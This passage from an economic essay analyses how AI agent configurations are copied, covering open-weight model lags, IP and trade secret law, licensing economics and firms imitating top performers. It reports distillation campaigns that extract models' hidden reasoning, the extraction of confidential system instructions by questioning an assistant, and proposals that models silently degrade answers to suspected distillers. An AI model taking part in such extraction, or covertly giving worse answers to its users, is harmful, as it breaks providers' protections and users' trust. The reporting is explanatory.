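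The company's advantage over an outside imitator is that it can consult a working original, or template. Often nobody knows exactly why the original works. D'Adderio, in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, explains why this is a reason to copy it exactly. If a new branch matches the original and still does badly, managers can compare the two to look for what went wrong. They learn much less from the comparison once the branch has made a dozen changes of its own. An outsider can't make the comparison at all, or can compare only what customers can see.

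Even insiders find exact copying difficult. D'Adderio spent three years studying an electronics company as it moved production of a computer server from one place to another. The staff were under pressure to reproduce the original process and to improve it, and they couldn't fully do both. They kept up two sets of practices, one for matching the original and one for changing it, and shifted their effort between them. Holding a process fixed during a complex transfer can delay improvements for months or years.

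The originator's advantage also depends on how complicated its strategy is. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, used a computer simulation to compare a firm reproducing its own strategy with a rival imitating it. Both succeed easily when the strategy is simple and fail when it is extremely intricate. At moderate complexity, the originator succeeds much more often if it has better information about the original success.

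Some arithmetic, much cruder than Rivkin's simulation, shows how this can happen. Suppose a strategy works only if all its choices are right, and that the originator reproduces each choice correctly 99% of the time and the rival 90%.

| Number of choices | Originator succeeds | Rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 25 | 78% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically never |

The gap is widest at about 25 choices. With far more than that, even the originator's small error rate is fatal.

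Now suppose the strategy is stored in files, as an AI agent's is. The originator copies every choice perfectly, so its success rate is 100% whether there are 25 choices or 500. A rival that has the files also succeeds every time, and the originator's advantage disappears. A rival without them still has to guess all 500 choices, with a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the files stay secret, the originator's advantage is therefore larger than it was for human organisations, and it keeps growing with complexity instead of fading.

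Even a rival with every file may not get the same results. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, simulated firms that copied different numbers of practices from high performers. Copying everything was only occasionally the best policy, even for firms that could. The best amount depended on how similar the two firms were, how strongly the practices affected one another, and how soon the imitator needed results. Where practices interacted, the approach that worked best between similar firms in the long run worked worst in the short run. Imitation also sometimes helped just by pushing a firm out of its old habits, after which it found improvements of its own.

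This leaves Firm A with a small edge over a rival with a stolen folder. When Firm A opens a branch in another city, it can bring the same model, price list and stock system, while its rival has to fit the folder to whatever it already uses. That could take weeks of testing, though probably not the years that a server factory might need.

### Can firms evolve by copying themselves?

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen says that human companies are very bad at replicating themselves. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and Branwen thinks companies have only the first two. If they could replicate, the business world would consist of the descendants of some extremely efficient firm of fifty years ago. Instead, big differences in efficiency persist between firms. A division spun off from a great company may inherit nothing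 of what made its parent great, and a company that a great company buys tends to keep its old character.

The chains are a problem for this argument because they do replicate, and in American retail they seem to have displaced many less productive shops. Branwen's claim is more convincing for companies that are harder to reproduce than a shop, such as aircraft manufacturers or research laboratories. He says companies are hard to reproduce because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy.

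Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, considers a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. It could copy its best engineer, or a small team that works unusually well together, as many times as it can pay for the computing power. It could also run copies of its chief executive in place of every middle manager. Successful firms could then replicate themselves and spread, which Branwen says human firms cannot do. Patel, who wrote the essay with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives only a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

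Patel expects automated firms to be much bigger than today's, because copies of the same AI could communicate very easily. He doesn't think one firm must absorb the whole economy. A large firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want unless profits and losses keep correcting them.

Patel also expects intellectual property to become more valuable once skilled labour is cheap. General Motors could hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it wanted, or run AIs that were just as good, and still not have Tesla's driving model or the millions of hours of driving used to train it. In the lag model, he predicts a large g and a long T. He argues for the large g in detail, but the long T assumes that rivals don't steal the files or find another way to the same ability. If they do, they can multiply that ability with the same technology the winner uses to multiply itself.

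### How fast knowledge leaks

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected the classic evidence on the lag from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

After a firm learns how something works, it still has to put that knowledge to use. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured this later step by how long firms took to cite earlier work. For the same set of companies, the most common delay before one firm used another's work averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations record when a firm builds on an idea, but it may have read about the idea much earlier.

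These studies suggest a lag of one to five years for industrial methods. An originator that began with 10% of the market would have between 12% and 23% when its rivals caught up if its growth advantage were 0.2, and between 45% and more than 99% if it were 2. If AI increased the growth advantage that much without changing the lag, one early success could be enough to take a market.

### How far open-weight models trail

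We have much newer figures for the model, the most expensive layer of a configuration. Several groups have measured how long an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one could already do.

The newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026). He used a general index of model scores to find when a publicly available closed model first matched today's best open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish and also found a lag of about four months.

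Private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, tend to give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests, nine public and eight private. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on both kinds. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch AI's Alexander Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

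| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General index | 3 (best American model: 6) |
| Epoch AI | May | General index | 4 |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | May | Nine tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 |
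| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI's evaluation shows that how far behind a model appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's. It scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. An owner who switches to an open model because of its published scores may therefore get a worse copy than those scores suggest.

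The private tests may make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and a host's mistakes can lower a model's scores. Some of the private questions have also passed through closed developers' systems, which might have raised the closed models' scores. However, *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag is even longer in everyday work, because the large closed developers focus less on tests and learn more from business customers.

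A single average also hides large differences between tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the leading American models at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. The leading models were able to run any code they liked in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. Open models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

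It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the comparison of 17 tests, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. But AISI's figure for hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, has fallen. Mozilla also reports that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. I wouldn't put much weight on that projection, because the other estimates differ even on whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

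The open-weight lag is an imperfect measure of the copying lag in the model, because an open developer may reach the same level through its own research, with or without help from distillation. It also covers only one layer of the configuration, and a furniture firm that rents the newest closed model has no lag on that layer. The open-weight lag may understate the lead of the closed-model developers themselves because, as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that uses its best model internally before selling it has a longer lead than the public record shows.

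### Is a lead of a few months enough?

An originator with 10% of a market must multiply its odds (its share divided by its rivals' combined share) by nine to reach half. To do that within an eight-month lead, it would have to grow at a rate that multiplies its odds by 27 in a year. With a three-month lead, the yearly multiple is over 6,500. No ordinary business grows that fast, so a single lead of the length found in these studies shouldn't let one owner take most of a market.

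However, a developer can follow one lead with another. Raschka's comparison uses scores that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached by June 2026 and its Claude Fable 5.1 by September. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in front. The open developers have caught up with where Anthropic was a few months ago, but Anthropic has pulled ahead again each time. A steady lag like this is the case of repeated wins, in which the leader's growth advantage never runs out.

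How much the leader then grows depends on whether customers need the extra ability. According to Mozilla, open and closed models can both do tasks of up to eight hours, and closed models are better at tasks of eight to twelve hours. A lead of three months or even a year may be worth nothing to a firm that wants quick replies to questions about desks, and g would then be close to zero, but it could be worth a great deal to a bank defending itself against new kinds of attack.

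Price can also reverse the advantage. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later and is about as good at AISI's shorter hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents, at the developers' advertised prices. Once a copy that cheap is good enough for a job, the originator may start to lose customers to it, which the simple lag model doesn't allow for.

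### What a rival can't download

Even if a rival copies a configuration perfectly and immediately, the two owners may still have different amounts of computing power. If two furniture firms have the same agent, but one can pay to run a thousand copies and the other a hundred, the first can answer ten times as many enquiries. It can also let each agent think for longer before quoting a price. Moonshot ran short of computing power when it launched K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers, even though it owned the model. Patel expects computing power to be the main constraint on automated firms, which would use the most on the decisions that matter most. He imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on an AI chief executive.

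A rival that copies firm A's files doesn't get its customers either. They may have signed contracts for the year, connected their ordering systems to firm A's agent, or got used to it. A rival with an identical agent has to offer them something extra to switch, and the cost of that uses up some of what it gained by copying.

Data is a less clear case, because it sits in files. But an owner can sell through an agent for years without showing anyone the records it learns from. A rival might learn from Firm A's files that the agent gives discounts, while Firm A learns from its sales history which customers would have paid the full price. *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, a 2026 post, advises every company to build up such knowledge in its own systems, with private tests of whether a new model improves the results the company cares about. The company should then be able to change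 models without losing what it has learned. A rival that rents the same model gets none of that knowledge. The owner still has to keep the records from leaking, which law and security can help with.

Capital may matter most in the long run, because a firm can use it to buy many of the other advantages. If Firm A was ahead for six months, it keeps the profit from those months even after everyone has copied its agent, and it can spend that profit on chips, lower prices or the search for its next improvement. The copiers, however, don't have to pay for the experiments that failed.

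## How do intellectual property, licences and secrecy change who gains?

Firm A would like to delay its rivals' copying or else charge them for it. In the model of the copying lag, an originator that starts with 10% of the market and has a growth advantage of 2 reaches 23% if its rivals need six months to copy its agent. If the law or a well-kept secret doubles the lag to a year, the originator reaches 45%. Firm A could also sell its rivals a licence on the first day. Its market share would then stay at 10%, but it would collect part of what the others earned with their copies. A rule that copiers can easily get around neither delays them nor makes them pay.

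Four kinds of legal protection might apply to an AI configuration. Copyright covers the words of a text or the lines of a program, but not the idea behind them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, and can win only against someone who acquired it by improper means (Bloomberg Government, *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*). A patent gives an inventor the exclusive use of an invention for about 20 years in return for publishing how it works. A contract can forbid almost anything, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

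| Layer | Copyright | Trade secret | Likely effect on a copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Doubtful | Strong until published | Deters theft of closed weights |
| Instructions | Wording only | Possible if kept private | Small, since a rival can reword them |
| Software and tools | Code, but not what it does | Possible if kept private | Rival must write its own version |
| Memory | Partial | Strong for customer records | Deters theft |
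| Outputs | Usually none | Weak | Small |

### Stolen files and departing staff

The law helps Firm A most against a rival that takes its files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while founding a company in China.

An originator can have difficulty suing a company that hires its staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of getting its secrets through former xAI employees. In an early ruling, Judge Rita Lin objected that the complaint described misconduct by those employees but none by OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that Lin ended the case in June 2026 without letting xAI amend its complaint again. Apple filed its own trade secret suit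 against OpenAI on July 10, and the law firm considers Apple's claim viable and xAI's hopeless.

Employees can also take the general knowledge they have gained to a new job. Firm A can't sue a salesperson for knowing that customers like quick answers. California, where many AI companies are headquartered, doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

Trade secret law matters a great deal for weights because copyright may not cover them. American copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), and a training program sets a model's weights. A developer that publishes its weights also loses trade secret protection for them. It can attach a licence to the download, but if it owns no copyright in the weights, it isn't clear what the licence permits that the law would otherwise forbid.

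Courts have paid more attention to whether weights contain copies of other people's work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and finds that the US copyright statute doesn't answer this question. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while a London court held that Stability AI's image model did not contain copies of the photographs it was trained on. A rival that copies a model could therefore face claims from songwriters as well as from the developer.

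Copyright covers instructions that a person writes for an agent, but a rival can have a model reword Firm A's rules and use the new version. Secrecy would protect more, though it is hard to maintain because the agent follows the instructions in front of customers. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had extracted its confidential instructions by questioning the assistant. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presented the suit as a test of whether such questioning is lawful. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that a recent trade secret claim of this type, which it does not name, settled before a court reached the merits.

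Firm A's program code has stronger protection, unless the firm uses a free program such as OpenClaw, which its rivals can use too. But copyright doesn't stop a rival from writing a different program that does the same job. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court even allowed Google to reuse about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code so that programmers could write Android apps in a familiar way. Coding agents can now do much of the rewriting, so copyright protection is worth less than it was.

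### Why outputs are hard to protect

A rival that distils Firm A's agent needs none of these files. No person wrote the agent's replies, so copyright probably doesn't cover them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both assign whatever rights exist in their models' outputs to the customer. Human work is different. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence (2025), which Ross appealed, a federal court in Delaware held that Ross had infringed copyright by training a competing legal research tool on summaries that Thomson Reuters's editors had written.

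Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* calls this a textbook proper means under American law. A competitor that distils a public model, paying for access and using its answers to build its own, looks much like a manufacturer that buys a rival's machine and takes it apart. The article also gives the opposing argument that a manufacturer studies a finished product, whereas a distiller seeks the reasoning and learned patterns that the developer spent billions to create. LawAI concludes that distillation as the leading developers describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim.

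Developers might rely on Compulife Software v. Newman. In that 2020 case, a federal appeals court held that a competitor could have misappropriated a trade secret by using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. LawAI considers the case a poor guide to distillation because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

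IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices*, which restates LawAI's analysis, gives another reason for doubt, which is that there was no evidence that distillers were getting the models' full hidden reasoning. That reason is weaker now, since OpenAI says people linked to Moonshot tried to extract this reasoning. A developer can plausibly claim that its model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret. American law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false names might qualify.

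European law seems no more helpful to developers. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people reverse engineer lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. Answers that thousands of users can see are also hard to call secret.

### Contracts and borders

Developers have tried to close this gap with their terms of service. Most commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A customer who does so breaks the contract, even if copyright law permits it. But the ban doesn't bind someone who buys saved conversations from a customer, as Anthropic accuses SenseTime of doing.

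American courts may also refuse to let a company use a contract to create a private copyright. Partly for this reason, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a firm that had copied its users' public posts (X Corp. v. Bright Data, 2024). Another open question, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, is whether terms that prohibit reverse engineering can make it an improper means of learning a secret. LawAI warns against calling every breach of a developer's terms theft, because the word would then have no limit.

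The dispute between SAS Institute and World Programming shows how hard such a contract can be to enforce abroad. World Programming, a British company, bought licences to SAS's statistical software, studied how it behaved, and wrote a competing program that could run the same scripts. The licence forbade reverse engineering. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licensee may study this whatever the contract says. In 2017 an American appeals court nevertheless upheld an award of about $79 million to SAS for breach of contract, fraud and unfair trade practices. The High Court in London refused to enforce the award in 2018.

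Anthropic would find it harder to collect damages from a developer in Beijing than from one in Britain, which is a close US ally with a similar legal system. It would have to prove who was behind thousands of fraudulent accounts, win in an American court, and probably ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. So far, the remedies Anthropic and OpenAI describe are closing accounts and strengthening technical barriers. The law therefore adds little to a foreign distiller's copying lag and doesn't make it pay. If two furniture firms are in the same city, however, a judge can order one to stop using the other's files.

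### Patents or secrecy?

Unlike the other protections, a patent applies even to a rival who had the same idea independently. But American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, and in Recentive Analytics v. Fox (2025) a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied known machine learning methods to scheduling television programmes and live events. A patent on letting an agent give discounts without approval would probably be rejected too. An inventor who does get a patent has to publish how the invention works, and people can read this in countries where the patent doesn't apply. A rival who uses a patented training method inside its own data centre is also hard to catch.

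Manufacturers had a low opinion of patents long before AI. In a survey that Richard Levin and three colleagues published in 1987, about 650 American research managers rated several ways of protecting the profits from new products and processes. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported in 2000 on a survey in which nearly 1,500 industrial laboratories estimated the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively.

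| Method | 1987, products (out of 7) | 1987, processes (out of 7) | 2000, products | 2000, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being first | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

In the earlier survey, secrecy protected processes better than patents did, but patents protected products better. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart, but usually can't see inside the factory. Firm A's agent is more like a process, because customers see the prices it offers and not the files behind them. Claude is a product that anyone with an account can study. If the old pattern holds, a furniture firm has a better chance of keeping its configuration secret than an AI developer that sells access to its model.

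### Hiding the reasoning

The developers are trying to change this by selling a model's answers while hiding its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, but customers see only a summary of it or nothing. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) reports that a student model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The comparison doesn't include the student's score before training on either, so a copier may still learn a lot from the summaries.

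*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to obtain this hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no evidence for this and told the reporter that it was withholding details for security reasons.

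Those 16,000 prompts would have yielded only 400 million tokens, even at 25,000 tokens each, the top of Lambert's range for the Claude campaigns. That is 2% of the tokens used in the comparable stage of training the open model Olmo 3. OpenAI gave no total for the whole month, but it seems to have caught the campaign while it was still small. It closed the accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, expanded its monitoring, and warned other developers, whose models had the same weakness.

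A second report, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, followed on November 20. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports its main result. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A copier using a method OpenAI didn't test might succeed more often.

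*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 12, gives early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the amount of reasoning text that actual distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" less of it.

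As one of several defences, Anthropic restricts what customers can change in a conversation that includes Claude's reasoning. According to its support pages, this applies to new accounts on some recent models and to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A separate program looks for and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Wallstreetcn reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. It also reports that Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on September 24, so that repeated attempts cost money.

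Blocking distillers burdens honest customers. Some have had to change their software, and the blocking program wrongly stops up to one in a thousand legitimate requests. Customers still pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

Whether a reduction of this size would stop a copier depends on how large the campaign was. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude could have yielded 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A tenth of that, 150 to 380 billion, is still many times more than Olmo 3 used, and a hundredth, 15 to 38 billion, is roughly the amount it used. Reasoning makes up only part of the total, so the true figures would be lower, but a very large campaign could probably withstand the smallest reduction in Anthropic's range.

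Anthropic acknowledges that its work against distillation may achieve little if attackers switch to less protected models. It also acknowledges that other companies have a reason to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A rival that only needs a model to negotiate furniture sales can choose the least protected one that is good enough.

The best evidence that the defences have lengthened anyone's lag comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed the planned November 2026 release of its next leading model, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That claim rests on one anonymous source, and delays are common in AI. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 on November 23, a smaller model that it says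 performs as well as models about three times the size.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not selling the model. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public until June, partly because it considered their hacking skills too dangerous to release, according to Fortune (2026). During those two months, a rival could not open an account and collect outputs, but Anthropic could not earn anything from the public. A developer that could earn more by using a model in its own business than by renting it out would have good reason to keep withholding it.

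### Sanctions and chips

The US government has mostly threatened Chinese companies over distillation and punished them over chips. ASIS International reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House official who later accused Moonshot, alleged in a memo that coordinated campaigns were extracting American models' abilities on an industrial scale. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, which Anthropic had not alleged in its own disclosure that month.

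The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which can't be right. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after both DeepSeek models had come out. The error is a reason not to treat the list as settled fact, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek of distillation.

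American companies need a licence to send controlled goods, such as advanced chips, to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any developer over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list. In November the department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives suspected chip smuggling as the reason.

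Congress has been slower to act. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. In Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, one of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, says China may choose to stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, wait for the American industry to run short of money, and then use the savings to overtake it. The percentages are Harrigan's estimate, but the reasoning fits the lag model, in which a copier that saves enough may prefer a steady lag to an expensive lead.

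A chip restriction affects a later step in copying, because a rival that has all the outputs it wants must still train a model on them. A new rule that took effect on November 19 limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

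That would matter even if each new model came out as close to the leader as before. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind on each release day. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to nine months between releases and averages six. If it releases one every year, its lag grows to 15 months and averages nine.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusations on September 9, calling distillation a common and neutral technique and accusing Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). China could restrict copying too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced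 models, which many American companies now use because they are cheap and easy to customise.

### Charging for the copy

An originator that licenses its configuration gives up its lead in exchange for money. Suppose each of the four furniture firms sells $10 million of furniture a year at a profit of $1 million, and Firm A's configuration adds $400,000 to the profit of any firm that uses it. If the three rivals copy it for free, every firm makes $1.4 million. If Firm A charges them a royalty of 2% of sales, each rival pays $200,000 and makes $1.2 million, while Firm A makes $2 million. All four firms now use the configuration and none has lost a customer, but Firm A earns 36% of the industry's profit.

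Firm A can use that money to grow. Say that every firm reinvests all its profit, that each dollar reinvested adds a dollar to yearly sales, and that the agent's benefit rises in line with sales. The rivals then grow by 12% a year and the industry as a whole by 14%. After n years Firm A's share of the market is

s = 1 − 0.75 × (1.12/1.14)ⁿ

which comes to 37% after ten years and passes half after 23. The firms use identical agents the whole time. Without the royalty, each would have stayed at 25%.

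Suppose instead that none of the four invented the agent, and an AI developer rents it to all of them for the same 2%. The furniture firms stay equal, and the developer collects $800,000 in the first year and more each year after that. A count of furniture sales would show the strategy spreading entirely by copying, but it would leave out the developer, which has grown because of the strategy.

The developer can't charge more than its model is worth over the next best choice. If a free open model would give a furniture firm $300,000 of the $400,000 benefit and cost no more to run, the firm will pay at most $100,000 for the better one. The developer can therefore charge a high rent only until someone offers a good enough copy, so it has reason to care about the copying lag even if it never competes with its customers.

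Some developers of open models have also begun to charge. The House committee says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It describes this as the second stage of a strategy in which Chinese developers, with state support, first sell at a loss to make foreign companies dependent on them. An ordinary start-up might also begin charging to cover its costs. In either case, an owner that built its business on a free model may have to pay for the next version.

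Strategies that fit in a sentence are hard to license. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Firm A would struggle to sell its rivals the advice to stop asking managers for approval, because describing the advice would give it away. Renting out a model avoids this problem, because a customer can test it for a week without receiving the weights.

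The originator also has to weigh royalties against the sales it would lose to licensees. Firm A can't deliver desks to a city 500 miles away, so it loses no sales by licensing its agent to a firm there. But if it licenses the agent to the shop across the road, it might lose more in sales than it earns in royalties. An owner who can expand quickly has less reason to license, so if AI lets firms expand much faster, more originators may decide not to.

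### What protection costs

The usual argument for protection is that nobody will pay to invent what others can copy for free. Suppose Firm A must spend $600,000 on experiments to find its $400,000-a-year improvement, and that once every firm has copied it, competition passes the whole gain on to customers as lower prices. If rivals need six months to copy, Firm A earns back $200,000 and would have done better not to try. It needs 18 months to break even. If Firm A expects this and doesn't run the experiments, customers lose too, because they never get the cheaper furniture.

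The leading AI developers have kept inventing even though rivals are only a few months behind, and the surveys of manufacturers help to explain why. A firm that is first to market, with good sales and service, can often make enough money before the copies arrive. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) finds, using an economic model, that distillation can also benefit users by raising the quality of the available models. The best level of protection depends on how much invention would stop without it, which none of this evidence measures for AI.

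Protection can also help one owner pull far ahead of its rivals. Variant's *License to Distill* argues that the leading developers' advantages compound, because they have economies of scale and use each generation of models to help build the next. On this view, the likely result is a monopoly, and distillation is one of the few ways a challenger can compete with far less money. Variant invests in companies that would benefit if courts accepted this argument. But the argument is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated wins, and a longer lag before rivals can copy would let a repeated winner take most of the market sooner.

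Secrecy has drawbacks that patents and royalties don't, because it hides a model from its users as well as from its owner's rivals. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning OpenAI withholds and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, a company that can't see its reasoning may notice only afterwards. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately show what a model is doing, as O'Shei concedes, but it is often the first sign of trouble.

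The American agencies go further and recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic met a similar objection when it released Claude Fable 5. The company told users that a weaker model would answer some requests, including those it classified as distillation, and that it would notify them each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out other safeguards, on requests about developing advanced AI, that Anthropic had described in a long safety document but left out of its announcement. Their stated purpose was to avoid speeding up AI development in general. Fortune reports that AI researchers reacted angrily. An outside researcher who gets a poor answer needs to know whether it reflects the model's limits or a decision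 to hold something back.

Governments can require some disclosure in return for the protection they give. Steptoe's *Refining IP strategy for AI models* warns developers that the transparency and documentation duties in the EU's AI Act can undermine their trade secrets, and advises them to combine patents and secrecy with contracts and technical controls. Regulators could reduce this conflict by reading sensitive documents in confidence, as they already do with chemical formulas and drug manufacturing methods. Officials could then check a model's safety without revealing its design to competitors, though independent researchers would still have to rely on the officials' findings.

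## Which strategies win when owners copy whoever is doing best?

A rival that gets past the secrets, contracts and licence fees still has to judge whether Firm A's configuration is worth copying, usually knowing only that Firm A is doing better than everyone else. Evolutionary theorists call it payoff-biased imitation when the probability of copying others rises with how well they appear to be doing. This would be a good way to spread good agents if each owner's profit depended only on its own agent, but competitors affect one another's profits. A firm can come top by doing something that lowers its own profit a little and its rivals' profits more, and once its rivals have all copied it, every firm earns less.

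### Three firms and one price

Suppose three firms sell identical desks in one town, and the desks cost nothing to make. Each firm tells its agent how many desks to sell per week, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number sold. If each firm sells 30, the price is $30 and each earns $900 a week. No firm could earn more by changing its own number while the others kept theirs, so this is the market's Nash equilibrium.

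One firm raises its target to 36. The price falls to $24, so the firm earns $864, $36 less than before. Its two rivals each earn $720, $180 less than before. An owner who compares the three results sees that the agent selling 36 desks did best, and copies it. Once all three sell 36, each earns $432. If one then tries 40, it earns $320 while its rivals earn $288 each, so they copy that too.

| Desks sold by each firm | Price | Weekly profit of each firm |
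|---|---|---|
| 20 | $60 | $1,200 |
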